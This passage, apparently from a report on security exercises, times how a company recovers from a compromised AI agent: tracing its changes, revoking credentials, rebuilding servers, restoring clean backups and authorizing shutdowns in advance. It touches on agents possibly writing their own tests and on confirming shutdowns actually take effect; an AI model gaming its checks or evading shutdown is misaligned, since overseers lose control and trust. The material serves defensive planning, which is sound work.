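| Trace its work | Staff have a list of changes they would defend to an auditor | One service account over the whole period |
| Review changes | Reviewers have finished and recorded their decisions | A random sample of 100 |
| Replace credentials | The old ones fail and the programs still run | 30, including some with no known owner |
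| Rebuild servers | A new server passes tests the agent did not write | One important server on a separate network |
| Find a clean point | Someone has opened a restored copy from before the date | One database |
| Keep working | The fallback has completed a real task | One day's urgent work |

To measure accurately how long a shutdown takes, staff should keep sending requests with the old credentials until none succeeds for several minutes, as the testers of Google's keys did. A message that a key has been deleted doesn't prove that the key has stopped working. Staff should also decide in advance who can order a shutdown. SANS notes that the Hugging Face post-mortem covers giving every agent a named human owner and authorizing shutdowns in advance.

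The people who maintain the company's models need to take part. Robert Saul, who leads the Amazon team that handles customers' cloud security incidents, said at the NIST workshop that these maintainers know where each model came from but may never have worked on an incident. SANS suggests other tasks to time, such as switching to a model the company controls if the supplier refuses to analyze the evidence. It also asks whether the team has practiced for two serious incidents in the same week.

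The company can then scale up the results. If two reviewers take eight days to check the 100 changes, each checks 6.25 a day instead of the assumed ten. At that rate, twenty reviewers would need 48 days for all 6,000, and Design A's total would rise from 46 to 64 days. The time needed to replace credentials is harder to scale up, because the few that everyone is afraid to replace can take longer than all the others combined.

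RockCyber counts the exercise as a success if the team either meets its target or identifies the exact step that stopped it. A company may do well when the exercise uses a date 30 days ago but get stuck when it uses one 180 days ago, because the logs and backups it needs no longer exist.
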